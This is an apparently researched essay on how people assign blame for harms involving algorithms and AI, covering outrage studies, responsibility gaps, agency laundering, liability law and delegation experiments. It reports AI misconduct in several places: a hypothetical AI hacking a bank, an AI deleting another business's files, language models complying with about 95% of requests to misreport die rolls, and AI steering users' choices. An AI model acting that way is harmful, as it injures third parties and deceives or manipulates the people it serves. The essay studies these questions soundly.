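Johnson had also blamed people in private. Schools Week's *Johnson considered sacking Williamson after Covid exam chaos* reports that on 21 August he told his advisers that the department needed "better ministers" and that he was thinking of "firing people". The department's most senior official left on the day of the speech about the mutant algorithm. In a note written two days before the speech, MacNamara had traced the trouble to the decision to prioritise preventing grade inflation and criticised the department for not testing the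 model's technical details. MacNamara called these conclusions initial, and the note doesn't show that Johnson had read them.

In FE News' *Boris Johnson and the ‘mutant algorithm’*, the head of a teaching union called Johnson's remark "brazen" and said his own government had created the disaster. Five years later, a lawyer at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) pointed out that Johnson kept saying "the algorithm". Johnson agreed that its designers had intended it to moderate grades. He took responsibility for choosing the wrong model but also called it "an accident of the great difficulties we faced".

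The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four UK nations had combined teachers' predictions, rankings and past attainment in broadly similar ways, which is further evidence against a rogue program. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the regulator worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash. Avoiding them would not have settled the dispute over grades, because somebody would still have had to decide how far to trust teachers' predictions.

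### Prejudice in people and in programs

A politician has some reason to blame a faulty program rather than a faulty decision, because people tend to be less outraged when a program does wrong than when a person does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, which reports eight studies, mostly about hiring. In the second, 770 Americans read about a technology company that employed almost no women. Some read that a human recruiter had systematically given women lower ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 at the recruiter's actions and 61 at the algorithm's.

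Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice in a program than in a person. Participants rated the recruiter's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who are already outraged may be quicker to see prejudice.

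The sixth study is a better test because it varied what people knew about the programmers. The 783 participants imagined that Amazon had used either a recruiter or an algorithm that discriminated against women. Some learned that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others from one known for treating them well. All participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
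|---|---|---|
| A human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no information about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When participants learned that the programmers were sexist, their outrage rose back to about the level for a human recruiter. People therefore seem to care about the motives behind a program as well as what it does. However, participants had also read that the sexist company systematically paid women less, which could have angered them by itself. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to avoid it in their seventh study by leaving out the programmers and describing the algorithm as either human-like or a tool. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100 but left outrage at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that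 making a program seem human also makes people more forgiving, which cancels the effect of the higher perceived prejudice on outrage.

In two of the studies, the basic difference in outrage at humans and algorithms was not statistically significant at first, so the researchers recruited more participants. This can make a chance result look real, but they announced the additions in advance and the findings held after a correction for multiple tests. Five further experiments, one with 1,503 people in Britain, also found less outrage at algorithms. The effect seems real, but it was fairly small in the British sample, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

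The difference in outrage may also be smaller among the people with most to fear. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was not quite significant. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they leave open how actual victims would react.

Participants judged the company differently from the discriminatory act. Before they learned of any discrimination, outrage at the company averaged 24 if an algorithm screened applicants and 11 if a recruiter did. Afterwards, the averages were about 65 and 60, not a significant difference. Discrimination by the algorithm added less outrage, but people already disliked its use. Using an algorithm may therefore not protect a company's reputation as well as the company expects.

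*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite about prejudice. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Perhaps people now assume that the program reflects someone's prejudice, but the brief conference summary reports no test of this.

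### Being watched, misread or steered

Outrage at a past wrong is different from fear of a future one. Artists who make masks against facial recognition have been unusually explicit about what they fear. Patricia de Vries, who studies art about algorithms, noticed that exhibitions had many more works about facial recognition than about other algorithms, and compared three of the mask artists.

Zach Blas made shapeless masks in workshops with LGBTI+ and minority groups, and objects to states using facial recognition to police and criminalise people. Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles that hide the pattern of a face from software. Harvey describes feeling always chaperoned, and worries about the purposes, still unknown, that the technology might serve. Sterling Crispin printed masks based on what recognition software counts as a face. Crispin fears a police state and a global technological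 organism in which humanity is lost.

Only Crispin's second fear is about technology with something like a life of its own. Blas fears institutions that already exist, and Harvey fears whoever may use the cameras later. The Hong Kong protesters who pointed lasers at police cameras in 2019 had a more specific fear, that the police would identify them and pass their data to Beijing.

As facial recognition becomes more accurate, the fear of being misidentified shrinks, but the protesters' fear of being watched grows. Thompson, whom London police held after a false match, would have been better off with a more accurate program, but a protester in Hong Kong would have been worse off. A government that answers every complaint by promising fewer errors therefore addresses only the fear of being misidentified.

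De Vries describes another fear, that recognition systems will nudge people into becoming docile tools of those whose interests the systems serve. This resembles Melley's agency panic, but the control belongs to governments and companies, which exercise it through the software.

De Vries, drawing on the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, thinks that such anxiety also contains a wish to be recognised. People want others to notice and value them but fear being exposed or judged. This is a subtle account of the masks, which hide the wearer's face from software while attracting attention from people. It's harder to apply to the protesters, who had practical reasons to hide. Artists whose work reaches exhibitions are also a poor sample of the public.

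De Vries had earlier written about "algorithmic anxieties" with the sociologist Willem Schinkel. In *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, Schinkel (2023) attributes these anxieties to algorithms having wide effects while being hard to locate or see into. Secrecy probably made the Trending Topics affair worse, but openness doesn't always reduce fear. Someone who finds out exactly how the police use her photograph may have more reason to be afraid.

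Minna Ruckenstein's interviews in Finland cover more ordinary encounters with algorithms. Ruckenstein distinguishes three patterns of feeling. In the first, people find algorithms pleasant and empowering. In the second, they are afraid of or frustrated by surveillance, the loss of privacy and the unequal distribution of information. In the third, good and bad experiences mix, and people are often irritated or ambivalent.

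The complaint about unequal information is aimed mainly at companies. An online shop can record everything a customer looks at, while she has little idea what the shop knows about her or how it will use that information. She may resent this and still like the shop's recommendations, so she may fear the shop even if she keeps using it. Interviews like these are good at revealing such mixed feelings but can't show how common each one is.

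### Misuse by people and AI acting by itself

The American survey figures on harm from AI combine the worry that companies and governments will misuse AI with the worry that AI will act on its own, so they don't show which worry is greater.

A survey could compare fear of people who misuse AI with fear of AI acting by itself by keeping the harm the same and changing who starts it. It could ask how likely a criminal is to use AI to empty thousands of bank accounts, and how likely an AI is to do so without being asked. It should ask about severity separately, because people may think that an AI is less likely to do this by itself but would be harder to stop.

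Some cases would still belong to both categories. If a company skips its safety tests and its AI agent then breaks into a bank, people may fear both the agent and the company's carelessness. The survey should also ask which protections people want. An off switch that only the company can use could reassure someone who fears the agent, but it is little help to someone who fears the company.

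## Whether blaming the machine reduces the blame on people

People who blame an AI agent for breaking into a bank may put less blame on the company that released it, or they may blame both. Philosophers have described two ways the company might escape blame. In the first, nobody deserves blame because nobody could have controlled what the agent did. In the second, the company deserves blame but uses the agent to hide its own part. An outsider may find these hard to tell apart, because in both cases the company will say that it could not have known.

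### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With ordinary products, the instructions for use determine who has control. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that.

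Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that keep learning while people use them. One example is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. It has to keep learning because traffic changes, for instance when one floor hosts a week-long conference. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and not defects. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Since society will not give up such machines, it needs another way to deal with these cases.

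Matthias's argument doesn't require the lift to be an agent. He sets aside whether such machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the people who make and use them. Those people escape blame because they lacked control, and the blame does not pass to the lift.

Not every harm without a culprit is a responsibility gap, though. Matthias also describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses the vehicle in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. The executive's wait isn't obviously more troubling than this. Cases in which one party profits from a machine and another gets hurt are more worrying.

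Matthias also asks for too much foresight. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't help decide who is responsible, because it can't rule out a particular error. But as Calderonio pointed out about autonomous weapons, people can foresee that a system will make errors without foreseeing each one. Matthias partly allows for this by granting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly warning of its dangers. A real responsibility gap therefore exists only if the event was unpredictable and the people involved either couldn't have foreseen that kind of harm or took every reasonable precaution against it.

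When AI agents write software, it can seem that no one is responsible for some of the choices they make. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent adding a feature to an app also decides how long the app keeps users' data. If a developer approves the change without noticing this, nobody may have made that choice deliberately. But the developer could have read the code, so in most such cases someone had control and failed to use it.

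Matthias has suggested different remedies. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. In 2023, Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That remedy makes sense only if these companies have more control than they admit.

### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham describe how an organisation can hide such control. They compare it to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business. In their first example, which involves no computers, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, then tells the protesters that the committee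 made the decision.

On their definition, someone launders their agency if they meet five conditions:

1. They are morally responsible for some area, such as the curriculum.
2. They give another person, process or thing a causal role in it.
3. They present this substitute as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure their own causal role.
5. As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of what happened.

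The last condition distinguishes laundering from honest delegation. Another head might appoint a committee because she believes in democratic government, even though she expects it to abolish the subject. This is not laundering, because she can truthfully explain what she did and why.

Their strongest case with software is the Houston school district. From 2012, the district used a company's secret formula to score teachers by their students' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct mistakes, because recalculating one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The district defended the formula as a reliable measure of student progress, but this did not explain why it had dismissed anyone, since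 a student's progress depends on much besides the teacher.

Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a program's prediction that he was likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it, but told trial courts not to rely on such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that nobody laundered agency in this case. They are probably right about the supreme court, which made clear that the judge was responsible. Their conclusion is less certain for the judge, who could have been influenced by the score and then found other reasons for the sentence. Rubel and colleagues mention this possibility, and a written account can't rule it out.

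They also argue that a company can launder its agency by claiming there is a responsibility gap. Suppose a manufacturer sells a learning robot toy without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler. When the toy does injure a toddler this way, the manufacturer says machine learning is opaque and nobody could have anticipated the injury. That directs attention to the robot's learning and away from the missing tests.

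This describes the careless manufacturer well. But a manufacturer that had tested the toy thoroughly might truthfully say the same thing, and the statement would then be part of an adequate account. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist. To tell laundering from a gap, one has to find out what the company knew, what it tested and what it could have changed.

### Separate ratings and shares of 100%

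An organisation can launder blame through a machine only if people who blame the machine then blame the organisation less. Joo tested this in three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), and the results depended on how participants were allowed to answer.

In the first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real events, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. For each additional point on that scale, they gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

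The second study used separate ratings, so participants could blame everyone as much as they liked. Some read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and likes *Star Wars*. Others read about an AI with no such description. People blamed Tay about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale, but did not blame any of the humans significantly less. If anything, they blamed the humans slightly more.

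In the third study, Joo again asked participants to divide 100% of the blame. In the scenario, an AI showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. One version named the AI "Tony" and said it made intentional decisions and played the guitar. Participants blamed Tony more than the nameless AI, and they blamed the company less when the AI was Tony. However, Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about 0.08 and 0.09, so neither difference would be statistically significant.

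In the first and third studies, participants' shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. These studies therefore can't show that blaming a machine makes people excuse humans, but they can show whose share fell. In both, the company's share fell and the programmer's did not, which is a reason for some concern about scapegoating. Even then, participants blamed the company more than the AI.

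Other experiments with separate ratings had mixed results. Petersen and Almor found some signs that describing an AI as an agent lowered the responsibility people assigned to the company, while Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in outrage at a company whether a program or a recruiter had discriminated. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that a person's rating can fall even when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

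The researchers asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that only gave advice, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash, depending on the version. Another 194 people read about a crash involving a warning device without AI. Participants rated the driver and the device separately, from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each rating changed when the device was active.

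| Device and outcome | Driver's responsibility | Device's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants strongly agreed that the AI assistant was a tool, yet they gave it some responsibility when it was active. They did not do this for the device without AI, which is convincing evidence that they judged the two devices differently. The evidence that they judged the two drivers differently is weaker. Longin and colleagues conclude that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility, but the driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. The likely range for that fall, about 6 to 29 points, overlaps with the range for the AI, about 17 to 38, so perhaps any working safety device makes a driver seem less responsible.

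The AI also received far more credit for avoiding a crash than blame for failing to prevent one, and the driver's rating fell more when a crash was avoided. This pattern would be of little use to a company that wanted a scapegoat. People seemed to treat the AI more like a helpful adviser.

### Mock jurors and a leaked novel

American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, so blame has a fixed total in real trials as well as in questionnaires. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 199 Americans who acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. Each juror judged two of four cases in which someone had lost $100,000, and divided the fault among the victim, the person who used an AI system, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

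At first, 36% of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the system had helped cause the harm. In one case, the AI deleted another business's files while trying to speed up a restaurant's website, and 37% of the answers gave it some fault. In a case about a weight-loss plan in which the AI had given a sensible warning, only about 10% did. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves were hardly more likely to blame the AI. This doesn't contradict Joo, because Joo measured how people saw the particular AI in the story.

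In one case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploaded it to an AI system to get feedback. The company that ran the system trained it on uploads unless users opted out, and the system later reproduced long passages for strangers, who posted them online. The author's publisher then cancelled his $100,000 contract.

One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. If the company had to answer for its product, it would take on the AI's 15%, for a total of 55%. If all three shared the 15% in proportion to their existing fault, the company would have about 47%. Instead, the participant's second answer raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

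The table shows what this would mean in money if the author's own fault reduced his compensation and each defendant paid only its own share.

| Where the AI's 15% goes | Author, company, editor | Author receives if both pay | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10%, 55%, 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| In proportion | 11.8%, 47.1%, 41.2% | $88,235 | $47,059 |
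| The participant's answer | 25%, 30%, 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The participant's verdict leaves the author $15,000 worse off than a rule that holds the company responsible for its system would if everyone can pay, and $25,000 worse off if the editor can't. It also leaves the company better off than it was before the AI was removed from the calculation.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". How common it was depends on the baseline. If the company is expected to take over all of the AI's fault, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the fault is expected to be shared proportionally, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

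The lower figure, 27%, is the better measure of people singling out the victim or the user for more blame. The higher figure includes people who just scaled up the remaining shares, and nobody had told them that the company should answer for the AI. Even 27% may be somewhat too high, because people sometimes change their minds when they answer a question twice. A comparison group that reconsidered its verdict with the AI still on the list would have shown how often this happens. Still, some participants assigned the AI's share to the company, and one explained, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

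Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. Under that rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. The author in the example could get $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. He still couldn't recover the $15,000 he lost because the participant shifted blame to him. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim, so the proposal would not have helped. It would also expose small AI companies to large claims for harms that were mostly someone else's fault.

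### What the law does with the machine's share

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal faced a simple version of the problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow this.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* reports that the tribunal's Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the website. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports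 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate and had to pay $812.02.

The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a full agent. An airport clerk is a separate person who makes her own decisions, but her employer is still generally liable for bad advice she gives customers in the course of her work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court held the employer liable for the combined 64%, which was enough to make it jointly and severally liable, so the employee's agency increased what the employer owed. The same reasoning would make the company's share 55% in the case of the leaked novel.

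A California statute, AB 316, rules out one version of the airline's argument. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, point to another person's fault, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The last of these defences leaves room for Matthias's reason for excusing people, that they could not have known. It will be harder to prove for a company that skipped its tests than for one that ran them.

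Colorado has a narrower new rule, in a law of May 2026 that replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination law, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. If a landlord rejects tenants because of a biased screening program, for example, the court could assign 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the landlord. The rule assigns no share to the program.

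Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to such things as animals and bodies of water. Ohio legislators introduced a bill to deny it to AI in 2025. Such laws prevent a court from treating an AI as a defendant, but by themselves they don't determine which person or company should pay.

Granting an AI legal personhood would not have to reduce its maker's liability. Employees are legal persons, and their employers can still be liable for what they do. But an AI with legal personality might be treated more like a subsidiary company, whose debts its owners usually don't have to pay. A developer could then put a risky agent into a legal shell with $1,000 in its account and tell victims to sue the shell. Timaite and Castelle's worry about "agency washing" is justified in this case. The problem is limited liability, though, and a legislature could grant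 personhood without it.

The European Union avoids much of the argument about fault. Its new product liability directive covers products released from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. The usual justification is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, as an American judge argued in 1944 in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Such a rule can compensate victims even when the manufacturer could not have foreseen the defect.

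### Whether blame is a fixed total

Compensation has a limit, because the author lost $100,000 and shouldn't collect it twice. But legislators can choose whether each defendant owes a share of that sum or all of it.

Moral blame is not a fixed total to be divided among people. For example, two burglars who carry off a safe together are not each half guilty. Matthias's argument also implies this, because in a responsibility gap people lose blame they would otherwise have deserved and nobody else receives it, so the total falls.

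A machine's choices can still make a person less blameworthy. In Carro and Lagnado's example, Henry asks an AI for money, and the AI decides to hack a bank. Henry seems less guilty than if he had ordered the hack, because he neither chose it nor expected it. If he had read that this AI hacks banks whenever someone asks it for money, he would be much more to blame, even though the AI would act just as independently. His guilt depends on what he knew and could have prevented, and the AI's independence matters only because it affects those things.

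Some of the people who gave lower ratings in the experiments may have been reasoning this way. That seems less likely for those who judged the driver with the AI assistant, because a driver who receives advice has more information than one who doesn't. They may have divided responsibility between the driver and the assistant, although nobody had asked them to.

One can therefore believe both that an AI system is an agent and that its makers are fully liable for what it does. Whether the makers also deserve blame is a separate question. A company that took every reasonable precaution may owe compensation without having done anything wrong, while a careless company deserves blame no matter how independently its AI system acted.

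The comparison with the burglars fails in one respect, because a court can punish both burglars, but blame has no effect on a program. The victim therefore gets no compensation for any share of the fault that jurors shift from a company to its AI. Leaving the AI off the verdict form prevents that loss but not the kind suffered by the novelist whose book was leaked. To prevent both, a judge would also have to tell the jurors to treat the AI's actions as the company's own conduct.

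## What delegation does to the people who remain in the process

A police officer who checks alerts and a manager who tells an AI agent to cut costs have both delegated part of a decision. The experiments on blame measured how onlookers judge such people. Delegation may also make the people who delegate feel less responsible, or lead them to ask for things they would not do themselves. If something goes wrong, they may be blamed for the actions of a machine they could hardly control.

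### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they had. But people can answer by inferring what caused an event, so their ratings may be a poor measure of how the action felt.

The other common measure is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. People tend to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they are. For example, someone who presses a key and hears a tone one second later might estimate the gap at 0.9 seconds. If she only watches, she might estimate it at 1.1 seconds. Researchers treat this shortening as a sign of agency that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

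*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, supervised an aircraft that needed a new heading whenever another plane blocked its path. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose the heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also entered the heading, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, participants only watched.

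With each increase in automation, participants estimated a longer gap between the command and its result, and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The first and third levels are the best comparison because participants pressed the same button in both. The only difference at the third level was that they no longer did the work leading up to the press, yet they estimated a longer gap between the press and its result. Someone who only approves a machine's proposals may therefore not feel that she made the decision, even if nothing happens without her approval.

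The experiment was small, with nine trials at each level. Automation had no clear effect on time estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds. The lower ratings were also accurate, since participants had contributed less.

### Working with an artificial partner

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. The analysis included only trials in which the participant had acted. In the first experiment, with 123 people, participants rated their control at 69 out of 100 when alone and 63 when Bobby could have stepped in. In the second, with 102 people, the ratings were 72 and 62. Bobby's presence made no significant difference when it could only watch, so its ability to act seems to have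 lowered the ratings.

Binding changed in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, participants reproduced the gap at 98% of its true length when alone and 91% with Bobby, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency when working with him. Le and colleagues propose that binding reflects how strongly people represent the link between cause and effect, while ratings reflect whom they consciously hold responsible. The evidence for the change in binding is fairly weak, even with both experiments combined.

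Other findings also cast doubt on binding as a measure of agency. Some experiments have found binding in chains of events that nobody intended, and a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, found none where theory predicts it. The ratings are probably a better guide to questions about responsibility, although people can persuade themselves to give a particular rating.

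In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied people who gave a computer an order. In their second experiment, a participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way to win or lose points. Binding occurred between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. But when asked, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly denied it if the computer had chosen at random.

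Didion and colleagues conclude that designers should prompt people to reflect on their part in an outcome, because the immediate feeling won't make them take responsibility. That may be good advice, but the experiment gives it limited support. The second gap began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's act, so the lack of binding is not very surprising. A better test would have had participants estimate the whole time between the key press and the ghost's movement.

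According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people feel less agency when they order another person to act than when they act themselves, so this loss of agency isn't limited to delegating to machines.

Writing with AI is closer to everyday delegation. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less control, less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it. These feelings may have been accurate, since a program had done some of the writing. The lower sense of responsibility is more worrying, because a reader who relies on a false statement in the text will still hold the person who signed it responsible.

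### A little control over a forecast

People often reject a forecasting formula once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that a small concession largely removes this reluctance. They asked people to predict where American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. After learning that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

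In the first experiment, 32% of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
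| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and she actually came in at the 80th, a participant who can adjust the forecast by at most 2 points can only raise it to 62, which hardly helps. Yet people accepted the model about as often with this limit as with a limit of 10, and they didn't adjust the forecasts as much as they were allowed to. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it.

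Participants had more than a feeling of control, because they could also refuse to use the model at all. Those who could adjust it made better forecasts on average, because more of them relied on the model, which forecast better than they did. In this task, unlimited freedom to overrule the model would probably have cost them money.

But the method doesn't depend on the model being good. A firm whose hiring software rejects capable applicants could let recruiters move each score by two points, and the recruiters might stop complaining. Their satisfaction wouldn't be evidence that they could correct the software's mistakes.

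In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) warn of a larger version of this problem, in which AI systems could increasingly determine what people do while people still believe that they are the cause. They argue that this could happen even if a system does exactly what its users intend, because the system can also influence those intentions. They support the argument with simulations rather than observations of people, so the effect remains a possibility to look for.

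The usual measures of people's sense of agency would be bad at detecting whether an AI agent had steered someone's choice. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, points out that researchers have mostly studied control over outcomes and movements, and have neglected whether people experience a decision as their own. Suppose an AI agent finds 400 hotels and shows a traveller three. She picks one and would probably report a lot of control. Neither her rating nor her estimate of how quickly the confirmation appeared would reflect the 397 hotels she never saw. To find out whether the agent had steered her, researchers would need to know what she would have chosen from the full list.

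### Asking a machine to cheat

People who feel less like the author of an act might find it easier to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants all saw the same ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

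In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program with rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
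| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues explain them by how explicit the lie has to be. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for money and leave the lie to the program, without having to write it down in a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

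The explanation is plausible, but the percentages probably exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have chosen the honest setting 14% of the time, which is about what the researchers found. They got the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead, but careless dial-turning would inflate those too. The drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected, is harder to attribute to carelessness because participants had to enter a false number.

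In Carro and Lagnado's story, an AI hacks a bank to get money for a man named Henry. People judged Henry to be less of a cause of the hack when he had only asked for money than when he had ordered the hack. If people excuse those who give vague instructions, and vague instructions also make cheating easier to request, a dishonest manager has two reasons to be vague. In Johnson and Verdicchio's hypothetical version of the Volkswagen case, a manager who never asks how the AI will pass the emissions test might not even feel dishonest.

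In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both people and language models, and they were hardly more willing to ask the models to cheat. In the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from machines than from people. In a tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they wanted machines to declare 83% of income and people to declare 85%.

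Human and machine recipients differed much more. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) followed about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The most effective remedy for the four models tested was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's request. A general reminder about fairness worked less well.

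An employer who replaces a clerk with a program may therefore lose a safeguard without noticing. If 100 managers each asked for fully false reports of die rolls, perhaps 30 or 40 human clerks would comply, compared with about 95 of those models. The managers would be no worse than before, but fewer would be refused.

Studies have linked delegation to both more selfish and more cooperative behavior. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient less. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated in a game about averting a shared loss. People may be more generous when they set a policy in advance than when they decide each payment in the moment, so the effect probably depends on the task.

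### The nearest human

A company can shift blame to an employee as well as to a machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

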